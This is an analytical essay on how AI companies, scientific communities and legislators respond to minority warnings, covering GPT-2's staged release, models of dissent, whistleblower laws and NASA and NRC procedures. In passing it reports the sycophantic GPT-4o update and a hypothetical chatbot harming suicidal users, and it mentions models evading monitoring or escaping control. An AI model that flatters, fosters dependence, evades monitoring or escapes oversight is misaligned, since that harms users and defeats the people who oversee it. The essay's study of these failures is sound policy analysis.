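In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. Futurism reported that the company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news or spam. Machine-learning researchers normally published their models, and some mocked the decision. In one popular Reddit post, a user asked whether to withhold a program that recognised handwritten digits, in case somebody misused it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

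OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the largest in November 2019, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. This showed that extremists could misuse the model in this way, but it wasn't evidence that any had. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

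The delay might have prevented some misuse, but probably not much. In a Cornell survey that OpenAI cited, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. Two graduate students at Brown University had released their own copy of the full model in August, so anyone determined to misuse such a model had several weeks to do so before OpenAI looked back on the delay.

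The sceptics were therefore right about GPT-2, as far as anyone can tell. OpenAI's broader warning about the technology has held up better. The company wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more coherent, and in May 2024 it reported that five covert influence operations had used its later models, though none had reached a large audience.

OpenAI's caution was also more reasonable than the mockery implied. It hindered other researchers, but only by delaying their access for nine months. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. Etzioni's institute had itself released a language model, Grover, in stages. The joke about handwritten digits did not address the fear, because a program that recognises digits cannot write a fake news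 article.

### When dissent does harm

Answering a mistaken warning takes time, and acting on it can waste resources. Philosophers have tried to specify when dissent does more harm than good. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner mainly discuss people who deny that humans are changing the climate. Such critics can force scientists to answer the same objections repeatedly. They can also intimidate scientists into avoiding a subject or understating their conclusions.

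Biddle and Leuschner distinguish risks to the public from risks to producers. If a regulator wrongly approves a dangerous pesticide, the public suffers, and if it wrongly bans a safe one, the manufacturer loses money. They argue that dissent from a scientific claim damages research when all of these conditions hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
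- It protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The producers and the public are largely different people.

Research that the tobacco industry funded to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer could meet all four of Biddle and Leuschner's criteria. But they designed the criteria for people who deny a danger, while most minority warnings assert one. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Parents who believed him left their children unprotected against measles, but his study does not meet the criteria because he was not protecting vaccine makers from risk. This does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claim only that meeting the criteria is sufficient for dissent to be harmful, but it means the criteria will miss many harmful false alarms.

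Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody can apply such criteria reliably. Scientists disagree about which standards matter and whether a study has broken them, and a dissenter may be challenging the standards themselves. People also disagree about which consequences are severe and who should bear a risk. A community that uses the criteria to exclude harmful dissenters may therefore exclude useful ones too. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address the reasons the public distrusts science than single out dissenters.

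The COVID-19 dispute supports their objection. In April 2020 a WHO official could sincerely have believed that rejecting the droplet theory would have severe consequences, because it would use up respirators that nurses needed. The official might also have thought that the petitioners broke the standards of evidence-based medicine, which favours clinical trials, because they relied on physics and reconstructed outbreaks. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes most of the WHO's expert group as clinicians trained in that tradition, who seem to have given limited attention to evidence about how the virus moved through air. The official would have been wrong about the scientific standards, but Biddle and Leuschner's criteria would have cleared the petitioners only because the petitioners wanted more protection for the public.

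The objection is weaker when the breach is obvious. Wakefield had misreported his patients' medical histories, and a community can reject falsified data without a theory of dissent. Cases are harder when honest researchers from different fields disagree about what counts as good evidence, as AI safety and AI ethics researchers often do.

### Giving up too early

A community of honest, reasonable researchers can abandon a good idea because of bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated researchers choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses the method that currently seems better, shares the results with certain colleagues, and updates their beliefs using the rules of probability.

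Researchers who use the established method learn nothing about the new one. If early results are misleading and everyone gives up on the new method, nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities in which each researcher heard from only a few others took longer to settle on a method, but were more likely to settle on the better one, than communities in which everyone heard everything.

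A simplified example shows why. Suppose a new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and the old one 50 per cent. Three teams each try the new treatment on ten patients, and abandon it if fewer than half recover. If the teams pool their 30 results and decide together, they have about a 10 per cent chance of wrongly abandoning the treatment. If each team looks only at its own patients, it has a 17 per cent chance of giving up, but the chance that all three give up is

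0.17³ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

Each team is less reliable alone, but somebody is much more likely to continue. The teams can compare results later, when they have more data.

Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium did cause many ulcers. Zollman suggested that medicine might have found the answer sooner if fewer researchers had known about the 1954 study. His simulations showed that stubborn researchers can also preserve an unpopular idea. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, the community may take an extremely long time to agree.

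Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general Zollman's result was in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that reduced communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. In easier problems, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable. The models also assume that researchers can keep testing both options and count the successes. Researchers can't repeatedly test whether AI causes human extinction, but they can repeatedly test narrower claims, such as whether a model evades monitoring.

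Zollman's result doesn't by itself excuse a community that ignores outsiders, because it matters who stops listening to whom. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2023), the philosopher Jingyi Wu used a similar model with two groups. The dominant group ignores or discounts evidence from the marginalised group, which uses evidence from everyone. The marginalised group tends to learn better, partly because it has more evidence.

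Wu's groups differ in social position, not in opinion, and produce equally good evidence, so a community that ignores careless research would not suffer the same loss. The marginalised group's advantage is also limited to what its members believe. They may lack the money to run tests or the power to act on what they learn, and their advantage shrinks if they start ignoring the dominant group in return.

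Together, these models favour a community in which a few people keep working on an unpopular idea and everyone else eventually looks at their results. No community can support every unpopular idea, and the models do not show which ones deserve support.

### Dividing 100 researchers between two risks

Suppose a community has 100 researchers and agrees that one risk matters ten times as much as another. It might seem that all 100 should work on the larger risk. That would be right if every additional researcher were equally useful, but the first few people on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. A common way to represent this is with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same benefit. If x researchers work on the main risk, the total benefit is

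10 ln x + ln(100 − x).

The best division is the one where moving another researcher in either direction would gain nothing:

10/x = 1/(100 − x), so x = 1,000/11 ≈ 91.

If importance were the only factor, about 91 researchers should work on the main risk and 9 on the secondary one. But work on the secondary risk may be more tractable, meaning that the same effort reduces more of the harm, or more urgent, because the opportunity to do it will soon pass. In the simplest version of the calculation, these factors multiply the weight of the work, so if work on the secondary risk is four times as tractable, the weights become 10 to 4.

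| Assumption | Main risk | Secondary risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 10 to 1 | 91 | 9 |
| Work on the main risk is twice as urgent | 95 | 5 |
| Work on the secondary risk is twice as urgent | 83 | 17 |
| Work on the secondary risk is four times as tractable | 71 | 29 |
| Work on the secondary risk is four times as tractable and twice as urgent | 56 | 44 |
| Ten people elsewhere already do equally useful work on the secondary risk | 100 | 0 |

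As the last row shows, a community can reasonably tell someone that a warning belongs to another field if people there are already working on the problem. Ten people working elsewhere can make the easiest improvements without this community's help. If nobody in the other field is working on it, the best division is still 91 and 9.

The result depends heavily on the assumed returns. Logarithmic returns never allow a community to leave a risk with no researchers, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Replacing ln x with ln(1 + x) makes that possible. If the main risk matters 10 times as much as the secondary one, the split barely changes, from 91–9 to 92–8, but if it matters at least 101 times as much, nobody should work on the secondary risk. People who think extinction outweighs every other harm by more than that could therefore accept diminishing returns and still reject the 91–9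 split. A few scattered researchers also add little to a problem that only a large team can solve. And people who disagree about the weights will disagree about the answer.

The example shows that most members of a community can be right to ignore a warning even when it would be wrong for all of them to ignore it. A researcher who keeps working on misaligned takeover after reading about gradual disempowerment may be right to do so, like the 91 in the example.

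### Tests to apply before anyone knows who is right

A community can check whether someone competent has examined the argument. The WHO's experts knew a great deal about infection but little about how particles move through air. A physicist might have exposed their mistake about particle size, and they could have consulted one without having to agree with Morawska.

A community can also ask whether its own view would meet the standard it sets for the warning. The WHO wanted stronger evidence for airborne spread than it had for spread by droplets. A higher standard is sometimes justified, for instance when the established theory has survived many tests, but then its defenders should be able to name those tests.

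Whether to act on a warning depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as the evidence. A measure that costs C and would prevent harm worth L if the warning is right is worth taking when the probability that the warning is right exceeds C/L. Suppose airborne precautions would prevent 50 units of harm. Opening windows at a cost of 1 unit is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 2 per cent, while a respirator programme costing 30 units is worthwhile only above 60 per cent. A community can therefore doubt a warning and still take the cheap measures. The rule fails when somebody claims an enormous harm without evidence, as in Pascal's mugging, so the community also needs some independent reason to take the probability seriously.

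A decision to set a warning aside is also safer if someone keeps studying the problem and the community has said what would change its mind. During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the version it had just published, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to release the largest version. Such a statement gives critics something specific to look for. Wu's model suggests that naming a person to watch the problem achieves little if nobody reads their reports.

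These tests give mixed results for the AI cases.

| Warning | Reasons to set it aside | Problems with how people did so |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover, in 2009 | AI was progressing slowly, and the AAAI panel supported some relevant research | The panel's report did not explain why scientists felt comfortable |
| "Stochastic Parrots" | One energy estimate was badly wrong | Google tried to stop the whole paper when it could have asked for a correction |
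| "Democratising Risk" | The paper was broad and skipped some obvious replies | Some reviewers reportedly objected because of what funders might think |
| Gradual disempowerment | Critics gave reasons for working on faster dangers first | Cheap legal preparations did not have to wait for agreement |
| Emotional attachment to chatbots | Weizenbaum had only anecdotes in 1976; by 2025 OpenAI had favourable user ratings | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and delaying the update would have cost little |
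| Loss of the ability to monitor AI reasoning | A company that acts alone may fall behind | OpenAI accepted the principle but has not said what loss of monitoring would stop a release |

OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 is the clearest failure. The testers' doubts were vague, but the company could have kept the existing model for another week while it investigated. Even a fairly small chance that the testers were right would have justified the delay.

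## What accountability exists when a warning is sidelined

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days and admitted that releasing it was a mistake. But no law required the company to answer the testers who felt that something was off, and it has not said whether any manager lost pay or responsibility over the decision. If OpenAI had fired a tester for continuing to object, the tester's legal position would have depended on the kind of harm they had warned about.

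A society can protect people who give warnings, require organisations to respond to the warnings, and impose consequences on those who wrongly dismiss them. Legislators have mostly worked on protection, which leaves a large gap because an employer can obey a ban on retaliation and still ignore the warning.

### Whom California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers in companies that train the largest AI models. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so an engineer without those duties who discovers a danger does not qualify.

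A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. Those rules require the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and they forbid false statements about catastrophic risk.

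A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

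An employee who claims retaliation under SB 53 has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for independent reasons. This helps the employee when a warning and a breach of confidentiality may both have played a part, as in the disputed dismissals at OpenAI. However, the law does not protect messages to journalists or outside evaluators.

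Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits California's AI law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

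### Two reports under the same law

Suppose a biosecurity tester finds that a model's filter misses half the requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, but managers plan to release the model anyway. At the same company, a researcher on user well-being finds that the model encourages suicidal people to withdraw from their families. She estimates that the model will contribute to 60 deaths a year. Both tell their managers and then the attorney general.

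| Requirement in SB 53 | Weak safeguards against weapons misuse | Emotional harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's job concerns critical safety incidents | Yes | Probably not, because the definition of such incidents does not include emotional harm |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident | Plausible, since one attack could kill thousands | No, since the deaths follow from separate conversations |
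| One of the three listed kinds of incident | Yes, expert-level help with a weapon | Probably not |
| A breach of the transparency rules, as an alternative | Yes, if the company's framework promised a working filter | Unclear |
| Likely result | Protected | Probably not protected |

The biosecurity tester could still lose. SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form elsewhere, so the company might argue that the model adds nothing to what is in textbooks. She would need reasonable cause to think otherwise.

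The well-being researcher's best argument would be that the company had broken its own framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, covers harmful manipulation. But SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and a court might decide that promises about anything else do not count as part of one.

The law's scope closely follows the dominant threat model of the companies it regulates, whose safety policies also focus mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two overlap because the legislature took the companies' voluntary frameworks, which its findings describe as an industry best practice, and made them mandatory. The whistleblower protection therefore probably does not cover an employee who warns about a risk that those frameworks leave out.

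Legislators could have addressed several kinds of harm in one law, although a narrow law is easier to apply and other laws can deal with other harms. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots, a child protection plan. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House announced its opposition.

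### What general employment law adds

SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, in place. That section protects employees in any job who tell a government agency or someone with authority at work about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a law or regulation. An engineer whom SB 53 does not cover can therefore still report a developer for breaking the act's transparency rules.

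Section 1102.5 might also help the well-being researcher. Since January 2026, another California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If she reasonably believes that her company's chatbot falls under that law and has no proper protocol, she can report a violation. But she may have no violation to report if her warning is that healthy adults are becoming dependent on the chatbot.

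Federal law also protects some reports of illegal conduct. Companies may not stop employees from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible securities fraud, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. None of these protections covers a warning about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every company obeyed every law.

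### Europe's wider definition

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers current staff, former employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants, if they had reasonable grounds to think the information was true. If an employer penalises them after they report, it has to show that it acted for other reasons.

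The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. For a little over eight months after the channel opened, the EU Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who reported a breach of the AI Act, unless the same conduct also broke an older law that the directive covered.

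Both hypothetical employees would have a better case in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines broadly enough to include serious effects on public health or fundamental rights. It also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The well-being researcher would not have to show that 50 people could die at once, but she would still have to connect her findings to one of these rules.

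The directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. Normally, they must either have reported the problem to the authorities first and received no appropriate response in time, or have reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for them.

### The stalled federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI. It would also cover reports of violations of federal law and of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

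This wording would probably protect both hypothetical reports, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require a single incident. It also lets an employee report a failure to respond, so an ignored warning could become grounds for a protected disclosure. A warning about a slow social change might still go unprotected, because the danger has to be specific.

An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. Like SB 53, the bill does not include journalists or outside researchers among the people who may receive a report.

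Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face attack to show why the bill is necessary. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack and told a government body. The federal law that covers "substantial and specific" dangers applies only to government employees. Sayidali and colleagues say that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. It also protects reports of broken transparency rules, but they are right that the federal standard is broader.

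The bill has support from both parties. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 whistleblower and AI groups also support it. It has made little progress since Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. By 26 November no House committee had begun to amend and vote on the House version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

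In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate voted in July not to start debating the bill, because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of funding. If Congress does not pass the protections by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

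Congress could also weaken California's law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If that voided California's transparency rules, employees could no longer report breaches of them under SB 53, even if its whistleblower section survived. A later proposal by one of the bill's sponsors would let states keep stricter rules.

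### The right to warn and the duty to reply

The employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use agreements or threats to vested equity to stop people from criticising them over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets. They would not punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other routes had failed.

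The letter mentioned inequality, manipulation and misinformation as well as loss of control, so it covered a wider range of risks than SB 53. But none of its four principles gives an employee the right to a reply. A company could accept all of them, pass every concern to its board and do nothing further.

Companies' own policies have a similar weakness. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024 after the scandal over its exit agreements, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In its scaling policy of the same month, Anthropic let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage public safety concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Forbidding retaliation and promising an investigation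 are useful, but an employee who disagrees with a release decision also needs to know who will decide, by when and on what grounds.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an anonymous internal channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any accused director. The law does not require a reviewer from outside the team or set a deadline for a decision, so a company might send monthly updates for a year without saying whether the employee was right. The Whistleblower Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, but the feedback only has to describe what the organisation has done or plans to do.

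The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with support from about 30 governments, describes the range of expert opinion. The January 2025 edition stated that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This keeps minority opinions on the record and helps outsiders who might otherwise assume a consensus. But readers usually cannot tell who holds which opinion or what evidence would change it, and no government or company has to respond.

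### How nuclear regulators and NASA handle dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more demanding procedure for its staff. An employee who disagrees with a technical or policy decision and cannot settle the matter informally can file a "differing professional opinion". The employee describes the agency's position, what is wrong with it and what could happen if nobody corrects it. If the submission meets the criteria, a panel, usually of three people, investigates. One member comes from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal to the agency's top official.

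The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to decide on staff safety objections within about four months but sometimes takes much longer. In 2013 Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that a newly discovered earthquake fault put the plant outside its safety limits and that it should close until the operator showed it was safe. The NRC rejected his argument in May 2014 and his appeal that September, but it published the case file, so people can read both his argument and the reasons for rejecting it.

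Another NRC employee, Joram Hopenfeld, warned in the early 1990s about cracks in the tubes that separate radioactive water from the rest of a plant's cooling system. In 2001 the agency's independent advisory committee found that several of his concerns had merit, and the NRC added them to its research plans. The procedure worked, but it took about a decade, and it does not remove the fear of retaliation. In an internal NRC study in 2018, some employees who had used the agency's dissent procedures said this had hurt their careers.

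NASA strengthened its process for handling dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had wanted images of possible damage to the shuttle's wing, but managers did not obtain them. Under NASA's current rules, a team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it or file a formal dissent. When there is time, the two sides write a joint account of the facts, their positions and their reasons. They present it to the next level of management, and the dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator. The dissenter receives the decision, and the project keeps a record.

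In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because insulating foam might break off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, explaining that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight does not show that Griffin had judged the odds correctly.

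The rules have not solved every problem at NASA. In the agency's investigation of the troubled 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner, published in February 2026, some staff said that managers had dismissed views they did not want to hear.

| Procedure | Who decides | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's internal channel | The company | None for a decision; monthly updates | Goes to officers and directors each quarter, but not to the public |
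| EU Whistleblower Directive | The company, or an authority if the person reports there | Feedback within three months; authorities can take six in justified cases | Confidential |
| NRC differing professional opinion | A senior manager, after a panel has investigated | A target of about four months | A case file, which the NRC can publish |
| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management, up to the administrator | No general deadline | Both sides' positions and the decision, in the project's records |

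Neither American agency has measured how many accidents its procedure has prevented, which would be very hard to do. But their experience shows that an organisation can give dissenters reasoned answers without letting each of them stop its work. Unlike AI companies, both agencies can deliberate without a competitor overtaking them.

A similar procedure might have helped OpenAI in April 2025. Testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have had to describe what bothered them, and a manager who was not responsible for the launch date would have had to reply. But it could also have discouraged testers from speaking up, since people with only a vague feeling may say nothing rather than fill in a form. NASA allows informal disagreement for this reason, and OpenAI would need to do the same.

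### Who admitted error and who paid

Even when a warning gets a good reply, people who dismiss it badly may face no consequences. The table shows what is publicly known about the six AI cases.

| Case | Who admitted an error | What changed | Who bore a known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover warnings | No institution, though Hinton revised his own estimate of the timing | Donors began funding research on a larger scale in 2015 | No penalty documented for early proponents |
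| "Stochastic Parrots" | Dean apologised for how Google had handled the matter | Google revised its research review but did not reinstate Gebru | Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs; Google lost staff and sponsorships |
| "Democratising Risk" | MacAskill expressed regret, but no reviewer has admitted trying to stop the paper | Prizes for criticism and some other reforms, none of which took control from large donors | Cremer reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors |
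| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody, and most published critics had answered the argument | A conference published the paper, and workshops followed | None documented |
| Attachment to chatbots | OpenAI called its decision to release the GPT-4o update wrong | OpenAI withdrew the update and promised tests for sycophancy | Affected users; OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over deaths and denies responsibility; Beiermeister lost her job for a disputed reason |
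| OpenAI dismissals | Altman admitted that the equity clause should never have existed; OpenAI defends the dismissals | OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it | Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs |

Leaders were more willing to apologise for a procedure or withdraw a product than to admit treating a critic's argument unfairly. Most of the people who lost their jobs had given warnings, although their employers dispute the connection. No manager is publicly known to have lost a job over how they dismissed a warning.

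A fair test of a manager who rejects a warning is whether the manager read the argument, consulted someone who understood it and gave reasons that made sense given what people knew at the time. Griffin could have passed this test even if Discovery had been lost. It would be wrong to punish managers every time they reject a warning that turns out to be correct, because they would then protect themselves by accepting weak warnings, and the organisation would waste time on false alarms.

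Holding people accountable for sidelining a warning requires records and someone with the power to obtain them. After the Columbia disaster, an independent board examined emails and transcripts of meetings, and NASA moved several shuttle managers to other jobs. Nobody has published a comparable inquiry into how an AI company handled a warning.

Courts may produce some of the evidence. Directors will find it harder to say they did not know, because SB 53 requires companies to share internal reports with them. Congress may obtain more evidence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both houses and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. In October, 20 House Democrats could only ask OpenAI about its dismissals, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

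The fines in SB 53 are small. A large developer that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. Only the attorney general can seek the fine. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers face these fines for breaking rules, and no rule requires them to treat a warning fairly.

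### Independent researchers

Most of these protections depend on a working relationship. Someone who studies AI at a university or at home on a foundation grant has little recourse if a funder, reviewer or online forum sidelines a warning. A private foundation can reject an application without giving reasons. Journal reviewers are usually anonymous, and many journals follow voluntary codes of conduct that authors cannot enforce in court. Forum moderators can remove a post, or readers can ignore it.

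Cremer and Kemp had university posts, which gave them some protection. Since August 2025, universities in England have had a stronger legal duty to protect academics' freedom of speech. But the duty applies to universities, so it would not have helped with the pair's main worry, that donors might stop funding their field.

Independent researchers who test AI models often depend for their evidence on access that the developer can withdraw, and the developer's terms of service may forbid the tests that would reveal a danger. In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. More than 350 people signed it.

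California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the office "shall review" incident reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Office decides whether to act. A researcher who is not on the panel has to persuade its members to send an alert.

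No law could reasonably require every scientist to read every warning. Kulveit's readers were free to stop after his paper's executive summary. The case for a duty to reply is stronger when an organisation controls something the researcher cannot get elsewhere, such as a public grant or a regulator's decision. Anyone can ask the NRC to take action against a nuclear plant, and if the agency refuses, it must explain why in writing. The US National Science Foundation sends rejected applicants their reviews and lets them ask for reconsideration if they think the process was unfair.

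Private foundations could also send applicants detailed replies. These would let critics see whether a reviewer had rejected their work because of its quality or its conclusion, though they would not give critics any control over the money, as some of Cremer's proposed reforms would have. Writing the replies would take time away from making grants, so a small foundation might offer them only to finalists.

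### False alarms, secrecy and cost

A duty to answer would attract mistaken warnings as well as good ones. Whistleblower laws allow for mistakes by protecting anyone who reasonably believes their report is true, because people would keep quiet if they were protected only when they were right. The Whistleblower Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

An invented example gives an idea of the workload. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees receives 100 formal warnings a year, and three people spend two weeks on each. That takes

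100 × 3 × 2 = 600 working weeks,

or about 13 people working full time, which is roughly 0.3 per cent of the staff. A large company could afford this, especially if it answered simple cases more briefly. A forum run by a handful of people could not. The load would also depend on how many employees felt safe enough to use the procedure, so a low number of warnings would not necessarily be good news.

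A more serious objection is that reports may need to stay secret. A report about a model's weakness could help someone exploit it, and a report about a new design could help a competitor. SB 53 therefore limits who can receive reports and exempts the reports from California's public records law. As a result, the public cannot check whether anyone answered them. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblowers' reports, with identifying details removed. The summary would be more useful if it also included how many warnings had led to a change and how long the replies took, which would not reveal trade secrets. With only a few reports a year, though, even a summary might identify the people involved.

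Companies also object to the cost of safety laws. When the Illinois Senate passed an AI bill modelled partly on California's in May 2026, the sharpest dispute was over a requirement for outside audits. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, calling audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The bill's revenue threshold of $500 million excludes almost all start-ups, which weakens his objection. The objection has even less force against an internal procedure for dissent, which costs much less than an audit.

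A large developer would probably lose more from delay than from the procedure itself. A company that paused a release for four months whenever an employee objected would soon fall behind its competitors. But an organisation can answer a dissenter without stopping its work. NASA did this with Discovery, which launched on 4 July 2006, less than three weeks after the two officials voted against it.
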